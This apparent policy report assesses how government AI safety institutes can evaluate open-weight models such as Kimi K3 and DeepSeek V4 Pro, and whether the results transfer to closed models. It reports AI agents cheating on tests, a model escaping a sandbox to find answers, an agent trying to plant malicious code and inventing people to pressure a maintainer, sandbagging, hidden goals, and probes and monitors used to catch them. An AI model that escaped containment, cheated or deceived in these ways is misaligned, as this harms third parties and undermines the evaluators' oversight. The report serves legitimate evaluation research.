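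The age of the processors also matters. In NVIDIA's tests of K3, 32 H200s produced about 113 tokens a second in total, while 16 of the newer GB300s produced almost 1,000. The GB300s also used a second, smaller model that guesses the next words in advance, so the processors do not account for the whole difference. At Spheron's price, 32 H200s would cost about $3,700 a day. Hyperstack paid $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day, for its 32 H100s, but it rented spare capacity that the provider can take back at any time, which could interrupt a test.

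### Renting someone else's copy

An evaluator can avoid most of these costs by using a copy of the model hosted by another company. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, seven providers were already offering it through OpenRouter, according to Willison. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. The evaluator pays only for the tokens it uses and does not have to send anything to Moonshot.

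When an evaluator uses a hosted model, the host controls the precision, filters and software. vLLM warns that V4 Pro's strongest reasoning mode needs a server that allows at least 384,000 tokens of context, or the model's answers may be cut off. K3 has to receive its own earlier reasoning in full at every turn. If the host gets either setting wrong, the model's scores could fall without any error message, and the evaluator couldn't inspect the settings. A host can also affect the results of a bias test. The copy of DeepSeek R1 on Amazon's cloud answered questions about China differently from the public weights.

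A hosted copy also limits the kinds of test an evaluator can run. Hosts rarely let customers read a model's activations. Some of the K3 set-ups in NVIDIA's guide can crash if a user asks for the probabilities of the next words, so a host that uses them might not offer those probabilities either. Evaluators would also have to send private test questions to another company, which could compromise a held-out benchmark. Hosts can add their own terms. DeepSeek published V4 Pro under the MIT licence, one of the least restrictive in common use, but anyone who tries NVIDIA's hosted copy must also accept NVIDIA's trial terms, according to NVIDIA (2026).

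A middle course is to rent a dedicated copy of K3 from CoreWeave, a cloud company, which runs each copy on at least eight GB300s. The customer does not have to set up the model, but CoreWeave chooses the software that runs it.

### What institutes can afford

The former officials' figures put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year and imply roughly $80 million for AISI. At Spheron's price, running V4 Pro on eight H200s for a month would cost about $28,000. Running K3 on 32 H200s for a month would cost about $111,000, or about 1% of CAISI's annual budget. An institute with $1 million a year could still pay for a month of V4 Pro, but a month of K3 would take 11% of its budget.

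Skilled staff are therefore likely to be the greater constraint. They are needed to write the private benchmarks, build the cyber ranges and find set-up errors. White-box experiments on the largest models take still more engineering. To make K3 faster, vLLM combines several steps of the calculation, leaves some intermediate values unstored and spreads the rest over many processors. Researchers who want to read the model's internal activity may have to undo some of these optimizations and accept a slower model.

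The best-known government tests of large Chinese open-weight models come from the American, British and Japanese institutes. The institutes in Canada, Singapore and South Korea could run similar tests if they have a few engineers who can operate a large model and some money to rent processors. They could use AISI's Inspect, as CAISI does, rather than build everything themselves.

The European Union also has publicly funded supercomputers. *Complex KDA* (2026), a study of the attention method in Kimi models, acknowledges EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, for access to machines in Italy, Germany, Portugal and Spain. Discoverer, a Bulgarian computing centre, has published *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide to running an earlier Kimi model on a single H200 server. The EU's AI Office and national institutes could seek time on machines like these, although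 they might have to wait. A delay matters less for a study of a model's internals than for a warning that people need within days of a release.

Testing costs also recur because developers update their models. In August 2026, DeepSeek replaced the April preview of V4 Pro with an official release. vLLM lists scores of 12.8 for the preview and 62.7 for the new version on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro was eight months behind applies to the preview. DeepSeek has left the preview online, so researchers can still repeat CAISI's test, but they would need to run new tests to measure the model most people now download.

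### What the licences allow

Evaluators need permission to run, modify and write about a model. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute V4 Pro as long as they keep the copyright notice. OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, which grants similar freedoms. Z.ai's terms have not stopped CAISI, AISI, Japan's institute or the security company Irregular from publishing their tests of GLM models.

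Moonshot AI wrote its own licence for K3, which lets anyone run, fine-tune and redistribute the model free of charge but sets two conditions for large businesses. A company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months needs a separate agreement before it uses K3 commercially. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". According to Metro Libre, K3.1 Pro has the same two conditions.

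Neither condition should affect a government institute. The licence does not forbid jailbreaking the model, removing its refusals or publishing results. It exempts internal use from both conditions only if the user keeps the model and its outputs from third parties. An institute that published K3's answers could lose this exemption, but it would still owe Moonshot nothing, because it does not sell access to the model or put it in a commercial product.

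The licence conditions can still affect evaluators indirectly. A large cloud company needs Moonshot's agreement to host K3 for paying customers, so evaluators who rent K3 from one depend on Moonshot. The licence also does not guarantee that the model is free of other people's legal claims. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reports that Anthropic and American officials have accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of American models. If a government acted on that accusation, hosts might withdraw the model even though the licence still allowed its use.

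### Suppliers that evaluators still need

Open weights let an evaluator test a model without the developer's consent, but the evaluator still needs processors, and the practical choices for models of this size are American. The set-ups described here use NVIDIA chips, and the main alternative that vLLM supports for K3 comes from AMD, which is also American. Even Moonshot ran some of its own benchmarks on NVIDIA's H20. The US government already controls exports of advanced chips, so it could make testing harder for a foreign institute without restricting the models themselves. An evaluator can rent chips instead of buying them, but then it depends on a cloud provider's capacity and prices.

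Most evaluators get the weights from Hugging Face, and NVIDIA's instructions for both K3 and V4 Pro require an account there. Moonshot's information page also links to ModelScope, a Chinese alternative. An institute can further reduce its dependence on Hugging Face by keeping its own copies of the weights, which take up 1.56 TB for K3. Hyperstack's engineers checked that all 96 files had arrived complete before running the model, and an institute that wants to repeat a test years later should check its copies the same way.

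An institute cannot store a model that the developer never publishes. China's draft export controls, which would also restrict AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities, were still open for public comment on 24 October, according to The Straits Times. They did not stop the release of K3.1 Pro's weights, but the final rules could stop later releases.

Developers might respond by offering their strongest models only as a service, or by publishing versions with weaker hacking skills, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. Foreign evaluators would then learn less about the most capable systems in China, and their stored copies would fall further behind with each new release.

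## Whether methods built on open models work on closed ones

Test software that a state evaluator develops on open-weight models works on closed models almost unchanged. Methods for reading a model's internals probably work too, but governments rarely get the access needed to use them. Findings about an open model's behaviour are a much less reliable guide to a closed model's, and the experience staff gain from testing open models becomes less useful the further those models fall behind the frontier.

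### Test software and tasks

Inspect, AISI's free testing software, sends text to a model and records its replies, so it works with both downloaded models and closed services. CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench, the set of browser flaws, to run in Inspect, and took the FrontierScience questions from a version that AISI distributes. It then gave the same tasks to GLM-5.2 and the American models. In June 2026 AISI released more of its evaluation software as the Engineering Playbook. An institute that has learned these tools on open models can use them when a developer lets it test a closed one.

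The same test can still measure different things on open and closed models. An evaluator with the weights can test the model alone. A closed service may add hidden instructions, filters, web search and other software, and an outsider sees only the combined result. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call this the credit assignment problem, because researchers cannot tell whether the model or the software around it produced a result. They conclude that outsiders can evaluate closed models reliably "only in principle".

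Filters can distort even tests in which nobody asks for anything harmful. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared several models as monitors, which read the record of another AI agent's work and score how suspicious each step looks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than the best open-weight monitors because their developers' services blocked some requests. An evaluator who did not notice this would have concluded that these closed models were poor at spotting sabotage.

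Developers may also hide a model's written reasoning. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model studied, all of them closed, tried to cheat in some of the institute's cyber tests. AISI defines cheating as taking actions that a task's rules forbid or that fall outside its scope. It wanted to know whether the models' reasoning revealed the cheating, but had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all the reasoning it writes, so staff trained on open models may come to rely on evidence that the developer of a closed model can withhold.

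A closed service can also change between tests. Michaelov and colleagues cite research which found that the ability of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to recognise prime numbers changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since retired both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the experiment. Developers could solve this problem by letting researchers choose an exact version, keeping it available for a reasonable time and giving credible assurances that it has not changed. Michaelov and colleagues know of no developer that does all three. A state evaluator could ask for these terms in an access agreement.

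Tasks that suit open models may also be too easy for the best closed ones. If GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench in Moonshot's tests is accurate, the benchmark can still rank open-weight models but cannot measure the limit of Astra's ability. An institute that wrote its tasks for open models would need harder ones before testing a closed model.

### Methods that read a model's internals

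Researchers usually cannot reuse a probe on a different model, because each model arranges its activations differently. They can reuse the training method and the training examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts and labelled each by whether the AI in it had contradicted something established earlier in the text. The labels depend on the text rather than on the model reading it, so researchers can use the same transcripts to train a probe for any model.

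The team used the collection to build probes of four designs for nine open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3 families. It then tested the probes on AI agents doing an ordinary task, some of which also had secret instructions to do something the user had not asked for. After each step, the team added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn, and compared the probe's scores. A step counted as suspicious if "No" scored as more likely to be a lie than "Yes".

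They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen guilty step a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives 50%. The best probe reached 98.7% on one set of scenarios, against 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions as text. The advantage was clearer with false alarms limited to 1%, when the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the guilty steps than Kimi K3 did as a monitor.

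An evaluator who tested probes on the larger Qwen and Nemotron models could still have picked the wrong design for Kimi K3. All four designs scored within five points of one another on those models. On K3, the simplest scored 89%, while the two that combined information from many layers and words scored 98%. The simplest design would therefore have ranked 11 in 100 pairs of steps wrongly, compared with 2 for the other two. A closed model might differ from all three families at least as much as K3 differs from Qwen and Nemotron.

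Every probe did far worse on the smallest model in its family than on the larger ones, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply probes to large closed systems. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters. The models' internal signal of being tested grew with size along a power law, meaning that each doubling in size multiplied the signal by the same amount. The paper presents this curve as a forecast for larger models.

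That forecast is uncertain because Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study, and all 15 models studied were open. The study measures how far AUROC is from 50%, which can never exceed 50 points, so the growth has to level off. The signal may also be weak in practice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one kind of probe could tell test prompts from real use in six models from four families, but the paper set its threshold for success at an AUROC of only 0.7, or 70%.

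Researchers have disagreed about whether probes can catch a model that denies a hidden goal. In 2026, Cooney, Africa and Irving tested probes on models they had trained to pursue a goal and deny having it, and found the probes ineffective. They published the models on the British institute's Hugging Face page. Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested seven of these models and one of their own, and reached an AUROC of 90.4% or more on five of the eight. They could test the same models because the weights were public.

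The results on the other models show that a probe can miss a hidden goal if evaluators do not create the situation that brings it out, and this is probably as true of closed models. The probe scored only 63% on a model trained to underperform at mathematics, which is the closest of the eight to sandbagging. The score rose to 93% when the text included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without such an example, the model did not necessarily believe that it had the goal. Another model promoted a fictional company to business customers but not to users of a free service. The probe caught 94% of this model's false denials when the model's instructions identified the user as a business customer, and 2% when they identified the user as being on the free service.

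Developers already use probes on their own closed models. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2026 design by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, which combines activations from several layers and scores text as the model produces it to block jailbreaks. OpenAI has brought in Goodfire for similar work on its own models. These methods evidently work well enough for the companies to invest in them, but outsiders cannot check their performance.

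Governments have much less opportunity to use these methods on closed models. Some research by AISI's Model Transparency team requires access to model weights, and Michaelov and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot study the internal mechanisms of a closed model. An institute could therefore become expert at studying the internals of open models but be unable to apply that skill to the models it worries about most.

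The institute could instead write the training examples and ask the developer's staff to build the probe, so the developer would not have to hand over weights or activations. The institute could then send new transcripts without labels and work out the accuracy itself from the probe's scores. It would still have to trust the developer to run the probe on the right model, but the developer could not easily fake a good result without knowing the labels.

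### Whether open models predict closed ones

Evidence from an open model can show that a behaviour is possible. AISI's contest on sandbagging, for example, showed that people can train a model to hide an ability from a team of skilled testers, and nothing about the method was specific to open models. It is much harder to use an open model to predict how often a particular closed model will show a given behaviour.

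The evidence is strongest for using open models to predict the abilities of closed ones. AISI and CAISI found that leading open-weight models matched closed ones from a few months earlier. In some fields the gap has been smaller. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on a test of practical biology knowledge. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. Testing any of these open models would have given a good estimate of the closed model's score. But the best models in that test, open and closed, scored within five points of the estimated level of human experts, so the test may not have been hard enough to separate them.

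Some open models may also resemble closed ones because their developers trained them on closed models' answers, a practice called distillation. Business Standard reports that Anthropic accused accounts linked to Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks, through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba denied it. If the accusation is true, the company's Qwen models may have picked up some of Claude's abilities and behavior. But a developer that wanted Claude's programming skill would have little reason to copy its refusals. Outsiders do not know how much of any model's training data came from closed models, so they cannot use distillation to better predict whether a method will work on a closed model.

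Open models also lag behind closed ones, so an open model that matches an older closed one gives evidence about a system that governments have already had months to test. AISI mostly does the reverse, using today's closed models to draw conclusions about later open ones, which requires access to the closed models.

Open models are least useful when a closed model makes a sudden jump. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* describes Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol as far above the earlier trend in cyber ability, and says no open-weight model had reached that level. An institute that tested only open models in the spring of 2026 would have seen steady progress and had to learn of the jump from the companies or from AISI.

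Predicting behavior is harder still, because open and closed models of similar ability often behave differently. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) measured how often models committed safety violations when controlling a robot that looks after patients. The median rate was 72.8% for 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for 26 closed ones. An evaluator who used a typical open model to predict the rate for a typical closed one would have predicted about three times the actual rate.

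An open model can be a poor substitute for a closed one even when both come from the same developer. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that agents built on gpt-oss-120b were much less safe than agents built with the same software on OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2, although the open model was competent at ordinary tasks. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored how 24 models behaved in difficult scenarios. The nine lowest-ranked models were all open, but gpt-oss-120b came seventh. Because gpt-oss-120b ranked among the best closed models in one test and well below them in another, no single correction could turn an open model's score into a closed one's.

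Open models do not always behave worse. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compared the cancer treatment decisions of nine models. Four of the five open-weight models made similar, cautious decisions and made fewer of the most serious errors than the closed models, which were more decisive. Nine models are too few for a general conclusion, and two of the open ones came from the same developer. Still, open models may share habits that closed models lack, so agreement among several open models could make an evaluator too confident that a result applies to closed ones.

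In AISI's work on cheating, more capable models did not cheat more or less often than weaker ones. AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how each developer trains its model. An open model may therefore behave quite differently from a closed one with the same test scores. The developer's training methods would help explain the difference, but they do not come with the weights.

Results from one closed model can fail to predict how another will behave. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which some agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. This happened in 9 of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (about 21%) and 1 of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%). The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. But if two of the strongest closed models differ this much on the same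 task, results from an older open model are unlikely to predict how either will behave.

The risk from a company's internal use of unreleased models depends on what the company allows its agents to do and how closely it watches them. An evaluator cannot learn either of these from published weights.

### The Frontier Security test and closed-model failures

In August 2026 the American firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had got onto the internet from a test environment built with Inspect and looked up the answers instead of solving the tasks. Early reports made this sound like a failure at AISI. *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, described the environment as AISI's. Avcioglu (2026), in *Chinese AI model escapes UK government testing sandbox, researchers say*, wrote that the institute operated it, and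 the OECD's AI incident database places the tests in Britain.

According to the fuller version of the Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2026), the American company Frontier tested the Chinese model independently. It used free software from Britain's AISI, which had no part in the test.

Frontier and AISI disagreed about who was at fault. Frontier called the gap a leak in the environment and said it had not meant to allow internet access. AISI answered that users are responsible for configuring Inspect and that it had published detailed guidance (Ticong, 2026, *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*). AISI has the better case because Frontier set up the environment. But a new national institute with a handful of engineers could also get the settings wrong if a specialist security company can.

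Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, took the episode as a sign that K3 lacks the internal restraints of American models. AISI's study of cheating gives little support for this, since all the closed models it tested tried to cheat, often by searching the internet for solutions, as K3 had done. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol as 12.6% of tests. Frontier published no comparable rate for K3 in these reports, so this evidence doesn't show whether K3 cheats more often.

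AISI had already experienced a more serious failure of its own, with closed models. In the July test, it deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, so the agents did not have to escape from anything. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic and stopped the test within an hour. They relied on general security monitoring because nobody had set up live monitoring for the test.

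Evaluators learned many of the same lessons from the two cases. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports Frontier's advice to block network access by default, allow only the connections a test needs, and check what a model did as well as its final answer. After its own incident, AISI decided to require staff to justify internet access for each test, and began to build live monitoring. It also added checks that tasks are solvable, because faulty instructions had led some agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules. Staff can learn all of these lessons on an open-weight model, and K3 harmed nobody during Frontier's testing.

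Training on open models could help evaluators gain access to closed ones, because a developer has more reason to share a model with an institute that can find real faults and contain a dangerous agent. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that countries will govern frontier AI through institutions with technical credibility, and names AISI as the leading example. OpenAI plans to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other companies to agree on safer ways to run high-risk tests, and institutes that have run such tests will have more to contribute. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues more broadly that open models let regulators, researchers and civil society take part in oversight and help set good practice.

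Skill with open models also has direct uses. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack on its systems because the safeguards on American models got in the way, according to Axios. A government security team that can run an open model has a similar option when a closed model's safeguards block its work.

But competence has not guaranteed access, since Anthropic refused to give AISI Mythos 5.1. AISI also built its reputation largely on closed models, so its history does not show that practice on open models persuades developers to cooperate. If Japan's institute's evaluation of GLM-5.3 led developers to offer it closed models, that would be better evidence.

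The argument against relying on open models is that staff who work only on them learn to handle systems several months behind the frontier. AISI's account of its July incident shows how this can go wrong. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier generations of models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had also not thought it necessary to tell agents to avoid deceiving people. AISI formed these habits on weaker closed models, and an institute without access to closed models would keep forming them.

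A team that had prepared for an agent like K3 would have guarded against stolen answers, but it might not have thought to protect a stranger on the internet from an agent with several false identities. Evaluators can learn the routine of testing well by practicing on open models, but they also need regular experience with new closed models to judge how much caution that routine requires.

### How to test whether findings transfer

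Researchers could measure how well results from open models predict results from closed ones by recording a prediction before they test the closed model. They would choose something they can measure on both, such as the share of runs in which a model cheats on AISI's cyber tasks. They would test several open-weight models of different sizes from different developers, and use the results to predict the figure for a closed model that nobody on the team had tested. They would write down the prediction, its margin of error and the result that would prove it wrong, and give a dated copy to someone outside the team. They would then test the closed model with the same tasks, agent software and limits, and with safeguards set as the prediction specified.

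The prediction should also beat a simple alternative, such as assuming that a new closed model will behave like the previous one from the same developer. One way to score it is

S = 1 − E_open / E_base

where E_open is the average error of the predictions made from open models and E_base is the average error of the simple alternative. Suppose that, over several closed models, the open-model predictions are wrong by 6 percentage points on average and the simple ones by 8. Then S is 1 − 6/8, or 0.25, and the open models have added some information. A score of zero or less would mean that evaluators could have done as well without them.

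The test of the closed model must be large enough to show whether the prediction was right. If a model cheats in about 12.6% of runs, 100 runs will measure the rate to within about 6.5 percentage points, and 1,000 runs to within about 2. If a developer gives an evaluator only a short period or a small number of queries, the evaluator might therefore be able to check a prediction about a common behaviour but not a rare one.

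A prediction can also be too vague to fail. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) fitted a line to the scores of 34 models up to March 2026 and then compared five models released in April with it. The line predicts a model's score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, from its score on SWE-bench Verified, the software test:

GPQA = 0.513 × SWE + 46.4

For a model that scores 80% on the software test, the predicted score is about 87%, plus or minus 16 points. The true score could be anywhere from 71% to 100%, a range that covers most strong models.

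The study fixed its line before the April models came out, a step most comparisons lack, but it did not predict closed models from open ones. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) comes closer to this. It trained a system on 12 weaker models to predict whether further training on a given dataset would make a model misbehave in a particular way, and held out the five most capable models for the final test.

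| Work | Predicted from | Checked on | What it lacks as a transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Forecasting* | 12 weaker models | Five stronger models, including the closed GPT-4.1 | Only one closed model among the five, and all five were already available |
| *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* | 34 models up to March 2026 | Five models released in April | No separation of open models from closed ones |
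| CAISI and AISI comparisons | Scores of open and closed models on the same tasks | – | No prediction, because the institutes matched the models after scoring both |

*Alignment Forecasting* also uses a simple rule that evaluators could adopt as another baseline. It predicts that a stronger model will develop a fault if most of the 12 weaker models did after the same training. To apply the rule across open and closed models, researchers would use only open models as the weaker ones and only closed models as the stronger ones. They would need the developers' permission to train the closed models further, or a service that sells such training.

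No published study appears to have recorded a prediction from open-weight models and then checked it on a closed one. AISI and CAISI are best placed to do this, since both can run open models and have tested closed ones before release. For example, AISI could have used its results on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 to record a prediction of how often GPT-6 Astra would cheat.

The same approach would work for methods that read a model's internals. Using only open models, an institute would choose a probe's design, the layers it reads and its alarm threshold, then predict its accuracy on a closed model. The developer or an embedded assessor would then build the probe and run it on transcripts whose labels the institute had kept private.

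Institutes without an access agreement could also publish predictions about the next closed model and check them through the public service after release, although filters would limit which abilities they could measure. To check predictions about the model without its filters, they could ask AISI or CAISI to run the tests and publish the prediction error.
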